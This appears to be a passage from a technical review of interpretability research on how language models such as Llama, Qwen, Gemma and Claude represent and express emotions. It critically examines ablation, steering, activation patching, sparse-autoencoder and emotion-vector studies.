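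The six runs differ only in the emotion word in the system message's instruction, since the event descriptions contain no emotion words. Wang and colleagues' ICML 2026 summary attributes any difference in activations to the emotion mechanism rather than the input, but the instruction is part of the input. A direction might therefore partly encode which word the instruction contained. In the first layer it probably encodes little else, because a classifier already separates the six emotions perfectly there, after the last token has had only one chance to draw on earlier tokens. *Whether, Not Which* found a related keyword confound in earlier emotion studies.

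To test the directions, the researchers removed the instruction and added each direction to the stream at the last token of the user's message, in layers 11 to 20. They scaled the direction to 8 times the root mean square of the stream's entries. The stream has 3,072 dimensions, so this is $8/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 14% of the stream's length, in each of the ten layers. The replies had the intended emotion 91.22% of the time. The rate was 67.71% for surprise and above 93% for each of the other five emotions. So the directions affect what the model writes, but this doesn't settle the worry about the instruction, because a direction that carried a trace of "reply in anger" would presumably also make the model reply in anger.

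### Ranking by contribution

For neurons, Wang and colleagues multiplied activation by alignment:

$$c_j = g_j\,(w_j \cdot v_e)$$

Here $g_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at the last token and $w_j$ is its write vector. They averaged $c_j$ over the successful prompted runs and ranked the neurons in each layer. To rank high for anger, a neuron must be active when the model is about to reply angrily and must write in the direction of anger. Unlike the entropy rule, this rule therefore does not select neurons that are almost never active.

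For heads, they zeroed one head at a time and recorded how far the projection score fell right after the attention output entered the residual stream. Head outputs are added together at that point, so the fall is exactly the head's own term, $h \cdot v_e$. Both rankings therefore use the same quantity, a component's direct contribution to the projection score, although they present the head measurement as a causal test, required because heads, unlike neurons, cannot be decomposed analytically.

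In the ablation experiment, they restored the instruction, zeroed the top $k$ neurons in every layer at the last token, with $k$ ranging from 2 to 128, and added up the projection scores of all 28 layers. The total score dropped steeply at $k=2$ and $k=4$ and then quickly levelled off. Zeroing up to eight heads per layer produced a similar curve. Zeroing random sets of the same size, averaged over ten draws, had almost no effect.

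For enhancement, the researchers computed a difference vector by subtracting the average activation under all six emotions from the average under one. They then removed the instruction and added this vector to only the top $k$ neurons or only the top $k$ heads. Scores rose steeply for small $k$ and then flattened, while changing random components had little effect. They concluded that the identified components are necessary and sufficient for emotional expression.

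### What "a few" amounts to

The researchers count components per layer. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) lists the model as having 28 layers, each with 8,192 feed-forward neurons and 24 attention heads. Those per-layer counts can therefore be converted into shares of the model's 229,376 feed-forward neurons and 672 heads.

| Zeroed in each layer | Total | Share of all neurons or heads |
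|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 56 | 0.024% |
| 4 neurons | 112 | 0.049% |
| 128 neurons | 3,584 | 1.6% |
| 2 heads | 56 | 8.3% |
| 8 heads | 224 | 33% |

Two neurons per layer is one in 4,096, far fewer than the 1% that Lee and colleagues selected. "A few" heads per layer is much less impressive, because eight heads are a third of the 24 in each layer.

The experiment cannot show whether emotion is concentrated in a few layers, because it selects the top $k$ components in each of the 28 layers. It would do so even if five layers produced nearly all of the signal. The flat part of the curve does show that, within layers, a small number of neurons contribute much more than the rest.

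### Why the score had to fall

The ablation results look like strong evidence of necessity because the targeted and random curves are so far apart. Much of that gap follows from how the researchers chose the neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and the stream enters its feed-forward sublayer with an anger score of 2:

| Neuron | Activation $g_j$ | Alignment $w_j \cdot v_e$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
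| A | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 4 | −0.5 | −2 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The stream leaves with a score of 2 + 6 + 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 8.5. Zeroing neuron A, which ranks first, lowers the score by exactly 6, to 2.5, but this loss could be read off the ranking without running the experiment. Zeroing a random neuron lowers the score by only 1.6 on average, and the average would be much closer to zero in a layer with thousands of neurons, where positive and negative contributions largely cancel. So the random control mostly confirms what the ranking already shows, that the top neuron contributes more than an average one.

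We can't tell from this how the reply changes. If later layers make the reply angry whenever the score is above 2, setting neuron A to zero reduces the score by 70% but leaves it above 2, so the reply is as angry as before. Steering can still work in this case, because it would raise a calm model's score from below the threshold to above it.

Summing the score across layers makes the numbers look even larger, because a neuron's output stays in the residual stream and counts again in each later layer. The directions in Llama's deeper layers are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities typically above 0.90. If neuron A, which contributes 6 points, sits in layer 20 and other components don't compensate for its removal, the score would fall by about 6 points in each of layers 20 through 27, or close to 48 points in total.

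The result is still partly informative. The ranking and the ablation used different sets of texts, so the same neurons evidently contribute across different events. The ranking also does not determine how quickly the curve flattens. Other components in later layers could have compensated for the ablated ones, but they did not do so fully.

Emotional expression can be measured more directly in the model's output. *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) examined IndexTTS2, a speech generator that takes its emotional tone from a reference recording. The selected heads and feed-forward units outperformed matched random sets on an internal measure. At strengths that gave the same internal score, intervening on this circuit changed the pitch, energy and brightness of the voice substantially more than steering along a direction did. Interventions with equal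 internal scores can therefore have unequal effects on the output, a possibility the Llama ablations leave open. The study covered only three emotions and one voice setting, with one reference recording per emotion and a single listener, so the selected components might partly respond to those particular recordings.

For text, nobody has yet shown that removing the components takes away the emotional expression. The October 2025 paper reports its ablations only as projection scores, and the summary for the ICML version claims success in inducing emotions but mentions no loss of emotional tone after ablation. An easy test would be to have the ablated model write its two sentences under the instruction "Always reply in anger" and give them to the same judge. A useful control would be to zero the fear components while the model replies in anger. Zhao and colleagues used this kind of control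 in their speech experiments, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison.

### The 560-component circuit

Wang and colleagues next combined the components into one circuit per emotion. They averaged the emotion's directions over layers 21 to 25 to get a reference direction $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$. They then nudged the output of one sublayer at a time along its own emotion direction and measured how far the model's final state moved along the reference:

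$$I = \frac{(h'_{\mathrm{final}} - h_{\mathrm{final}}) \cdot v_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\alpha\,\sigma}$$

The nudge has size $\alpha\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the typical magnitude of what that sublayer adds. A sublayer with a high $I$ strongly influences the final emotion.

The circuit has a budget of 560 components, an average of ten for each of the 56 sublayers. Every sublayer gets a minimum quota, and the rest of the budget is divided among sublayers in proportion to $I$. The researchers wanted to include the early layers because the model can still attend to their states while it writes. The circuit therefore covers the full depth of the model by design, and the paper's conclusion attributes emotional expression to "distributed internal computation".

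The circuits for different emotions have a mean overlap of 0.056 in neurons and 0.454 in heads. Wang and colleagues infer a dual architecture, in which each emotion has its own neurons but all emotions share pathways through the attention heads. They do not say how they calculated overlap, which makes a large difference for heads. If each attention sublayer contributes ten of its 24 heads, a circuit includes 280 of the 672 heads, or 42%, and two random circuits would share an average of 4.2 heads per layer. The overlap expected by chance is then 0.42 as a share of each circuit, or 0.26 as a share of the two circuits combined. The reported 0.454 is barely above the first figure but well above the second. Chance overlap would be higher still if the number of heads varied between layers.

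The neuron figure is far above the chance level of about 0.001, but it is low partly because of the method rather than the model. Subtracting the average over the six emotions makes the six directions sum to zero (before scaling), so a neuron that writes toward some emotions must write away from others. It cannot rank high for all six unless its activation changes sign. This limit does not apply to heads, because the same head can copy "anger" from one instruction and "fear" from another. Some difference between neurons and heads would therefore appear even if neither were specialized.

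### Inducing emotions through the circuit

The paper's strongest result comes from adding the difference vectors to a whole circuit, without any emotion instruction. GPT-4o-mini judged 99.65% of the 2,880 test replies (480 for each emotion) to have the intended tone. The tables imply ten failures, nine of them for anger. All the replies meant to express surprise succeeded, compared with only two thirds under steering. Prompting failed about 30 times, but errors by the automated judge could explain a difference of about 20 replies.

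This test measures expression in actual text and avoids the circularity of the projection score. Some of the replies are vivid, with exclamations like "Whoa?!", and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model generates the emotion internally instead of complying with an outside cue. I'm less sure, because the difference vectors came from runs with an instruction, so adding them back may restore the internal trace of being told to sound surprised.

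The result also doesn't show that these 560 components are special, because the paper gives no success rate for replies after adding the same kind of signal to 560 random components or to all of them. The selection would have captured everything needed if adding the signal to all components worked no better, but the choice of components would matter less than the signal if random ones worked nearly as well. Perhaps ten of the 24 heads in every layer receive the signal, so a good part of the emotion direction enters the stream throughout the model, which is not very different from steering in 28 layers instead of ten. The comparison between the two methods also depends on hand-picked strengths and layers, so the gap between 91.22% and 99.65%, more than half of which comes from one emotion, surprise, may be weak evidence about circuits as such.

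### The neuron results in Qwen2.5-7B

The researchers repeated the work on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and published full tables for it. The model has 28 layers with 28 attention heads each (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024) and 18,944 neurons per layer (*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, 2026), or 530,432 neurons in total. The table shows how far the summed score fell when the researchers zeroed the top-ranked neurons.

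| Neurons per layer | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Fear | Surprise | Disgust | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 156 | 153 | 71 | 178 | 200 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 397 | 354 | 403 | 287 | 409 | 406 | 1.3 |
| 128 | 657 | 607 | 636 | 549 | 674 | 669 | 9.8 |
| 512 | 837 | 796 | 796 | 740 | 834 | 839 | 41.7 |

The top two neurons in each layer, 56 in all, lowered every emotion's score more than 14,336 random neurons did. But they had only 10% (fear) to 24% (disgust) of the effect of the top 512 per layer, and reaching roughly half that effect took about 16 per layer. From eight neurons per layer upward, each doubling lowered scores by a further 60 to 120 points, including the last, from 256 to 512.

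Wang and colleagues call this the same long-tail pattern as in Llama and conclude that "only a few localized units dominate emotion expression". The effect per neuron does shrink quickly, but the total effect is still growing when 2.7% of the model's neurons are set to zero. The many small contributions together outweigh the largest ones, which is evidence against a few neurons dominating. The tables also omit the intact model's score, so readers can't tell whether a drop of 200 is nearly all of the disgust signal or a small part of it.

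Comparing ablation with enhancement roughly indicates how specific the top neurons are to an emotion. The ranking uses a neuron's whole contribution, including any activity that is the same for all six emotions. A neuron with an activation of 5 under every instruction and an alignment of 0.4 with anger always contributes 2 to the anger score, so it outranks a neuron that contributes 1.5 under the anger instruction and nothing otherwise. Ablation sets a neuron's activity to zero, while enhancement adds only the part that differs between emotions. If a neuron is active under only one emotion, the difference from the six-emotion average is five sixths of its activation, so enhancement should add about 83% as much as ablation removes. In the tables for Qwen, enhancing the top two neurons per layer adds 28% to 41% as much. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts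 and effects in later layers need not be symmetrical, but it suggests that much of what ablation removed was not specific to the emotion.

### Random heads in Qwen

The random control for attention heads fails at the smallest size. The table again shows points lost, comparing the range over the six emotions with the result for random heads.

| Heads per layer | Targeted (lowest to highest emotion) | Random |
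|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62–153 | 129 |
| 2 | 151–225 | 171 |
| 3 | 186–287 | 240 |
| 4 | 241–355 | 210 |
| 8 | 434–562 | 323 |
| 10 | 375–515 | 358 |

Zeroing one random head per layer lowered the score more than zeroing the top-ranked head did for every emotion except surprise. Targeted heads had a larger effect than random ones for all six emotions only when at least four heads per layer were zeroed, and at ten the margin for happiness had almost disappeared. These results contradict the paper's general statement that random components make a negligible difference, although that statement is true for neurons.

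Removing any 28 of Qwen's 784 heads may disrupt the model enough to weaken whatever it was about to do, including following the instruction. The ranking measures each head's contribution only within its own layer, so it can miss heads that have large effects on later layers. Enhancement distinguishes the selected heads from random ones more clearly than removal does. Adding the signal to the top head in each layer raised scores by 17 to 112 points, compared with about 1 point for random heads. So the selected heads can carry emotion-specific content, but the evidence that Qwen relies on them in particular is weak.

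### When the tone did not follow

Inducing emotions in Qwen's replies was also much harder. The table shows the percentage of test replies with the intended tone.

| Emotion | Llama, steering | Llama, circuit | Qwen, steering | Qwen, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 93.33 | 98.12 | 0.60 | 18.33 |
| Sadness | 96.04 | 100.00 | 4.90 | 56.66 |
| Happiness | 99.58 | 99.79 | 93.30 | 86.67 |
| Fear | 96.88 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 40.62 |
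| Surprise | 67.71 | 100.00 | 92.60 | 94.79 |
| Disgust | 93.75 | 100.00 | 3.70 | 100.00 |
| Average | 91.22 | 99.65 | 32.52 | 66.18 |

The circuit doubled the average success of steering, but it needed twice the signal strength used in Llama and still failed on anger more than 80% of the time. Sadness appeared in 96% of replies to bad outcomes and 32% of replies to good ones, so the modulation seems to compete with the tone the situation would normally call for. Some of the success on happiness may come from that normal tone, because an assistant tends to sound pleased about good news anyway. The paper gives no rate for unmodified replies, so readers can't subtract this effect.

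These results provide a rough check on whether the projection score tracks expression. With eight neurons per layer, close to the circuit's average, enhancement raised the score most for surprise, then disgust, happiness, sadness, anger and fear. Success in the text followed almost the same order, which supports the score. For heads, however, anger had the second-largest increase at every size, yet it was the emotion the text most often failed to express. Six emotions are too few to establish how well the score tracks expression, but an internal signal can evidently grow a lot without a matching change in the reply.

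Wang and colleagues attribute the steering failures to safety training, in which developers train a model to avoid harmful output. They think this training makes Qwen resist negative emotions induced by manipulating its activations. The steering success rates fit this explanation well, at over 92% for happiness and surprise and under 5% for the other four emotions. Qwen does express anger in 96% of cases when a prompt asks for it, but this is compatible with the explanation because a model could learn to stay pleasant unless the user requests otherwise.

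The circuit results fit the safety-training explanation for Qwen2.5 less well. Disgust is a negative emotion, and the circuit induced it every time, even in replies to good news. It is also unclear why safety training would suppress sadness and fear, which are hardly harmful, or why Llama's instruction-tuned model shows no comparable resistance. Evidence from newer Qwen models also counts against the explanation. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* steered Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B along two axes, one from unpleasant to pleasant and one from calm to excited, and the emotional character of the text changed steadily with steering strength. Those models were trained differently, so this result does not refute the explanation for Qwen2.5.

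Alternatively, the settings may simply have been wrong for Qwen. The layers that worked in Llama may be too early or too late in another model, and the strength may be too weak. The doubled signal in the circuit experiment suggests that strength matters. Steering Qwen2.5-7B over a range of layers and strengths would test this. So would repeating the experiment on the base version, which has had no safety training. If the base model's output also stayed calm, safety training could not be the reason.

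## Intervening on layers, attention outputs and sparse features

The ablations by Wang and colleagues did not show whether some layers matter more for emotion than others. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* by intervening on whole sublayers in ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They conclude that emotion inference is "functionally localized", mainly in attention sublayers near the middle of the model. Later work on smaller units places emotion deeper in the model, though the two results conflict less than they seem to.

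### Moving an emotion from one text to another

The texts came from crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,800 short event descriptions whose writers labelled what they had felt with one of twelve emotions or "neutral". Each prompt gave the model two solved examples, such as "My dog died last week" with the answer "sadness", and then a new event. The models chose the writer's label roughly 40% of the time or more, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% by chance. Tak and colleagues analyzed only the texts that a model had labelled correctly, at least 2,700 per model. Their results therefore apply to correct inferences, and errors could arise elsewhere in the model.

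The researchers first trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, probe accuracy on the residual stream levelled off by layer 10. In the other models, it also levelled off near the middle layers. A small nonlinear probe did much better than the linear one in the early layers, so some of the linear probe's improvement with depth comes from a change in how the information is encoded.

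To test whether the models use this information, the researchers turned to activation patching. They ran the model on a source text and saved an activation. Then they ran it on a target text with a different emotion and inserted the saved activation at the same layer and token position:

$$x_t^{(l)} \leftarrow \hat{x}_t^{(l)}$$

The rest of the computation continued as usual. Suppose the source is "A housemate came at me with a knife", labelled fear, and the target is "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler", labelled pride. If the model now answers "fear" for the cobbler sentence, the inserted activation carried enough information to determine the label. Patching usually disrupts the model less than zeroing because the model produces the inserted activation for some text.

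Tak and colleagues patched five consecutive layers at a time. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the residual stream had no effect in the early layers and usually transferred the emotion from about layer 10 onward. Patching the last layers is bound to work, since the stream at the last token determines the answer there. The sublayer results are more informative. Patching attention outputs worked only around layers 9–11, and patching feed-forward outputs worked only in slightly later layers. The other models had similar peaks near their middle layers. The researchers infer that attention heads in a few layers gather emotional information from the text, and that the feed-forward sublayers then process it.

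Ablation gave consistent results. Zeroing the sublayer outputs in layers 9–11 did the most damage, and in layer 10 the attention output mattered much more than the feed-forward output. Beyond layer 10, zeroing a layer's attention output at every token position had little effect. Layer 9 is also the first in which the last token attends to the emotionally important words of the event.

The location is approximate, because a window of five layers covers nearly a third of this model. When the researchers patched one, three or five layers in 200 pairs of texts, smaller windows transferred the emotion less often, although the peak stayed at layer 10. Transferring the emotion took wider windows in larger models. Several neighbouring layers therefore seem to contribute to the effect.

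As a control, Tak and colleagues kept the prompt format but asked for the first word of the text. The final layers then mattered most, so the middle layers are not the most important for every question in this format. But copying a word doesn't require understanding the event, and the middle layers might matter most for any question that does. Asking where the event took place would be a closer control.

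### Changing the appraisal

According to appraisal theory, a person's emotion depends on how they judge the situation, such as whether it is pleasant or who caused it. The writers in crowd-enVENT had rated their events on judgements like these. The cobbler scored 5 out of 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency (someone else being responsible), while the knife attack scored 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency.

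Tak and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict each rating and used the probe's weights $v_a$ as a direction for appraisal $a$. Since appraisals are correlated, they removed everything the direction shared with the other appraisal directions and added the remainder to the residual stream:

$$z_a = (I - P_{-a})\,v_a, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \beta\,\frac{z_a}{\lVert z_a\rVert}$$

Here $P_{-a}$ projects onto the space of the other appraisal directions, and $\beta$ sets the strength.

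At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, adding pleasantness made the model answer with joy and pride more often, and subtracting it produced more sadness, guilt and anger. Adding other-agency increased anger, and subtracting it increased guilt. Raising pleasantness while lowering other-agency increased pride and eliminated joy, which fits the idea that pride is pleasure in something one did oneself. The same interventions gave implausible results in the early layers, such as less joy after an increase in pleasantness, and had little effect in the late layers.

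These results do not show that the model infers an emotion by way of appraisals, because the pleasantness direction overlaps with the directions for joy and pride, so adding it also pushes the stream directly toward those answers. Tak and colleagues removed overlap with other appraisals but not with emotions, and they caution that appraisals may merely be correlated with emotions in the model. Direct overlap would also explain the pattern across layers. Adding an emotion direction works only from about layer 9, and the overlap between appraisals and emotions fades to near zero by the last layer, so appraisal steering should work only between those points. One could test the overlap explanation by removing the emotion directions from the appraisal vector before adding it.

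### Detecting emotional content and naming the emotion

The event descriptions in crowd-enVENT often contain emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* used 96 vignettes without them, written by a clinical psychologist. One describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate beside a photo and a small urn. The vignettes cover eight emotions, each in three topic areas, and 96 neutral texts match them by topic. For comparison, the study also used 80 crowd-enVENT texts with explicit emotion words. It tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

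Probes separated emotional from neutral vignettes perfectly in all six models (AUROC 1.000) and reached this score in early layers. Identifying which of the eight emotions a vignette expressed was harder, with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99. This was 4.6–6.7% lower than on the keyword-rich texts in the 1B models and 1.1–1.9% lower in the larger ones.

Style is an unlikely explanation for the probe's perfect separation of emotional and neutral text. The emotional vignettes read like scenes from a story, but neutral stories written for the study with similar sensory detail and sentence structure scored 0.04 on the emotional–neutral probe, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes. Words like "urn" could still help the probe, because they suggest an emotion without naming one.

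The drop in the eight-way task is harder to interpret. The two sets differ in authorship and style as well as keywords, so inserting emotion words into the same vignettes would have been a cleaner comparison. An eight-way choice is also more difficult than a two-way one, so the gap between the tasks could exist even if the model used the same mechanism for both.

Patching provides better evidence that detecting emotion is separate from identifying which emotion it is. When the study inserted activations from keyword-rich texts into runs on keyword-free vignettes, the model named the vignette's emotion more accurately, whichever emotion the source text expressed. The study concludes that the patch transferred a signal that emotion was present, but not which emotion. Patches from non-emotional texts would help confirm this, since an easy example might improve performance for other reasons.

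This differs from the result of Tak and colleagues, whose patches transferred the emotion label itself, even though the two studies share some models. Differences in the type of text or the details of the patching might explain this. Successful patching in one setting does not guarantee that an activation carries the same information in another.

### From syntax to emotion

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions. It chooses these from a dictionary with many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Each entry is called a feature. Only a few features are active on any one text, so a feature tends to have a clearer meaning than a neuron.

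*From Syntax to Emotion* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) applied existing autoencoders to the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used 9,870 texts whose writers had reported one of six emotions, and put each into the prompt "In this text: …, the emotion implied is:". At the final token, they kept the 5% of features with the highest average activation for each emotion. The autoencoders come with short descriptions of their features, which the researchers grouped into 82 topics. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the topics into syntax, concepts and emotion.

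In all three models, syntax features dominated the first phase, features for situations and events emerged in the second, and emotion features emerged in the third. For example, when Gemma 2 2B (layers 0 to 25) processed a text about an aeroplane dropping in turbulence, a feature for stunts and action scenes in layer 16 influenced one for evacuations in layer 17, which influenced the first fear feature in layer 18. More fear features appeared after that, up to the last layer.

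Shu and colleagues argue that probes succeed in the middle layers because the model represents concepts correlated with emotions there, before it represents the emotions themselves. Their probe on Gemma 2 2B distinguished positive from negative texts at layer 5 and reliably told fear and sadness from anger after layer 13. It didn't separate disgust from anger until layer 17, and it still confused surprise with joy at the last layer.

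The distinction between concept and emotion features depends on how the features are described. A feature that responds to bereavement counts as a concept, even if the model uses it almost only to infer sadness. The patching results are also compatible with concept features activating before emotion features. If a patch in the middle layers replaces a representation of baking with one of an attack, later layers can turn the new situation into "fear". The middle layers could therefore carry the information that determines the label before any feature that humans would describe as fear is active.

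### How few features drive the answer

To find features that influence the answer, Shu and colleagues zeroed the third-phase features one at a time and measured how the score for an emotion label changed. They kept the 5% with the largest average effect. Next, they zeroed second-phase features to see which ones changed the selected third-phase features, then repeated this for the first phase. The table shows how many features they kept. A feature can count for several emotions.

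| Model | All distinct features | Phases 1–2 | Anger | Joy | Sadness | Fear | Disgust | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 105 | 28 | 31 | 36 | 28 | 30 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 256 | 64 | 72 | 87 | 74 | 75 | 56 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 12 | 30 | 39 | 32 | 32 | 22 | 18 |

The 105 features in Gemma 2 2B are about one in 4,000 of the features in its autoencoders. This total depends on cutoffs chosen in advance, as does the 1% of neurons that Lee and colleagues selected. It also includes related signals more than once. Several features for fear and anxiety appear in different layers, and they may partly reflect the same signal because the residual stream carries information forward.

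In each model, a third-phase feature influences about two emotions on average. Some of these features have little to do with emotion. One that influences all six labels in Gemma 2 2B relates to programming, and another responds to colons, which is unsurprising because the prompt ends with one. Zeroing a feature can lower every label's score by the same amount without changing the model's choice. Measuring the gap between the scores of the correct label and the runner-up would have excluded such features.

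In a second experiment, Shu and colleagues trained multipliers to strengthen or weaken each selected feature and measured the effect on the model's answers. They used F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. The average F1 over the six emotions rose from 0.55 to 0.66 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.62 to 0.71 in Gemma 2 9B and from 0.63 to 0.70 in Llama. Adjusting the same number of random features made no difference. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2 2B, adjusting only first-phase or only second-phase features raised the score from 0.55 to 0.56 or 0.57, while adjusting only third-phase features raised it to 0.63.

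Disgust had few features. Most had weak effects, and none had a description that mentioned disgust. Shu and colleagues conclude that the models represent disgust weakly and infer it by combining related concepts. But six examples in the prompt raised Gemma 2 2B's F1 score for disgust from 0.28 to 0.61, so the model evidently had much of the information already and rarely chose the label. A larger autoencoder might also contain a disgust feature that this one lacks.

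Masking "disgust neurons" in Llama 3.1 8B caused the largest loss that Lee and colleagues found, which seems to contradict the idea that disgust is represented weakly and diffusely. But these neurons may respond mainly to explicit disgust, since Lee and colleagues used synthetic dialogues that expressed it vividly, while Shu and colleagues used people's reports of real events. Surprise had even fewer features than disgust, but some of them had large effects, so the number of features is a poor measure of how strongly they influence an answer.

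These tests all concern emotion recognition. For expression, *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) also uses emotion representations built from sparse autoencoder features, and reports that they can steer the emotional tone of a model's text.

### Why the depths differ

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) gave two models Reddit comments to classify and averaged the activations over all tokens instead of using only the last token's. They then trained a classifier for each pair of emotions. The table compares their results with those above.

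| Study | Measurement | Model | Layer | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues | Label transfer by patching attention outputs | Llama 3.2 1B | 9–11 of 16 | 56–69% |
| *Whether, Not Which* | Best eight-way probe, keyword-rich texts | Llama 3.2 1B | 11 (instruct), 12 (base) of 16 | 69–75% |
| *Whether, Not Which* | Best eight-way probe, keyword-rich texts | Gemma 2 9B | 22 (instruct), 33 (base) of 42 | 52%, 79% |
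| Choi and Weber | Best separation of emotion pairs | Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 42 | 48% |
| Choi and Weber | Best separation of emotion pairs | Mistral 7B | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Shu and colleagues | First fear feature in the turbulence example | Gemma 2 2B | 18 (numbered 0–25) | 70% |

Some of the variation comes from the models, since Choi and Weber used the same method on two models and found peaks at 48% and 84% of the depth. Comparing peak layers can also exaggerate small differences. In *Whether, Not Which*, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B peaked at layer 32 and its base version at layer 18, but the exact peak means very little because the AUROC on keyword-rich texts was at least 0.998 in every model.

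Token position matters most in the early layers. Tak and colleagues and Shu and colleagues always end their prompts with a colon. This last token starts with the same vector for every text and can differ only after attention heads have copied something to it, so accuracy measured there is bound to be low in the first layers. When Choi and Weber averaged over all tokens of a text, average accuracy in Gemma 2 9B exceeded 0.9 in every layer, including the first. Tak and colleagues probably located, in part, where emotional information reaches the position at which the model answers. The model may have worked out some of that information earlier, at the words describing the event.

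How early emotion appears also depends on the task. In *Whether, Not Which*, detecting emotional content reached its ceiling earlier than naming the emotion. In *From Syntax to Emotion*, the probe separated positive from negative texts well before it separated similar negative emotions. The clusters that Wang and colleagues saw from layer 9 of 28 are not comparable with these results, because their instruction already named the emotion.

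None of these studies varied task, token position and model separately, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the differences in the table. Much of the disagreement between Tak and colleagues and Shu and colleagues probably comes from what they count as emotion. A probe or patch can succeed as soon as the model represents the relevant situation, but a feature counts as emotional only if its description mentions emotion.

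### How many units a band of layers contains

Layers 9–11 of Llama 3.2 1B contain 96 attention heads and 24,576 feed-forward neurons. Patching a layer's attention output replaces the summed contribution of all 32 heads in that layer, so the result would be the same whether one head carried the emotion or all of them carried a little. An emotion can therefore be localized to a few layers and still be spread across many heads and neurons within them. Patching one head at a time within layers 9–11, and then groups of heads, would show how many of the 96 are needed to transfer the emotion.

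Intervening on sparse features works at a finer scale, but it also doesn't show whether an emotion depends on a few heads and neurons or on many. Many heads and neurons may write to one feature's direction, so a model's answer could depend on a single feature and still depend on thousands of neurons.

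## Emotion as directions spread across layers

Studies of emotion directions start from the residual stream as a whole and do not identify which neurons and heads wrote the emotion there. Tigges and colleagues (2023) did an early study of sentiment, summarized in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026). In the transformers they examined, positive and negative text differed along a single direction, and changing the activation along it changed the output. Some of the signal was at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as names and punctuation marks. Later studies look for many emotions instead of one scale, and the largest is by Sofroniew and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

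### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues drew up a list of 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "calm" to "desperate". They had Claude write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels each emotion, without using the emotion word itself. With 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, every emotion got 1,200 stories, for a total of 205,200. They then ran the model on the stories and computed a vector for each emotion at each layer:

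1. Average the residual stream over the tokens of a story, starting with the 50th, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average the results over all stories for the emotion.
3. Subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
4. Remove the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most.

In symbols,

$$v_e = (I - P)\Big(\bar{x}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{x}_{e'}\Big)$$

where $\bar{x}_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$ and $P$ projects onto the directions from step 4. To find those directions, the researchers applied principal component analysis (PCA) to activations on neutral transcripts. PCA lists the directions along which a set of vectors varies, starting with the one that accounts for the most variance. They kept as many as they needed to cover half of the variance.

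For example, one of these directions might track whether a text is dialogue. If angry stories contain more dialogue than others, the raw anger vector points partly along that direction. Step 4 removes this part, along with any emotional content that lies along the same direction. The step seems to matter little, since Sofroniew and colleagues got qualitatively the same findings without it. When Hollowell repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B, step 4 removed 18% of the variance among the emotion vectors.

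The vectors also respond to emotions that a text only implies. For example, the "afraid" vector scores high when someone whose phone is almost dead writes about a break-in. Sofroniew and colleagues used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model for most of their analyses.

### The arrangement of the vectors

In a PCA of the 171 emotion vectors, the first component accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It correlates with human ratings of pleasantness at r = 0.81 across the 45 emotions that have such ratings. The second component accounts for 15%, separates serene states from angry or playful ones, and correlates with ratings of arousal at r = 0.66. (As Hollowell points out, some figures in the paper give 27% and 14%.) These components roughly match the two dimensions psychologists most often use to describe emotions, but together they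 account for only about two fifths of the variance. Sorting the vectors into ten clusters grouped joy with excitement, sadness with grief, and anger with hostility.

Cosine similarities between every pair of emotion vectors, calculated at 14 evenly spaced layers from the central part of the model, formed much the same pattern from the early-middle layers to the late ones. This comparison covers only how the vectors are arranged relative to one another within each layer. Fear and panic can be neighbours in both layer 20 and layer 40 even if the fear vectors of the two layers point in unrelated directions.

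Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the geometry very surprising, and they expected even simple word representations to show something similar. Hollowell's experiment with Gemma supports this expectation for pleasantness. Hollowell averaged the static input vectors of the tokens in each story, without running any layer of the model, and applied the same steps to the averages.

| Measure (Gemma 2 27B) | Input vectors only | Layer 31 of 46 |
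|---|---|---|
| First component and human pleasantness ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of the arrangement to layer 31 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The arrangement in the first twelve layers resembles that of layer 31 (0.89) only slightly more than the arrangement of the input vectors does. The apparent emotion geometry in the early layers may therefore be little more than the vocabulary of the stories, since sad and joyful stories use different words even when they never name the emotion. Arousal is the exception because the network has to compute most of it.

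### Words early, situations late

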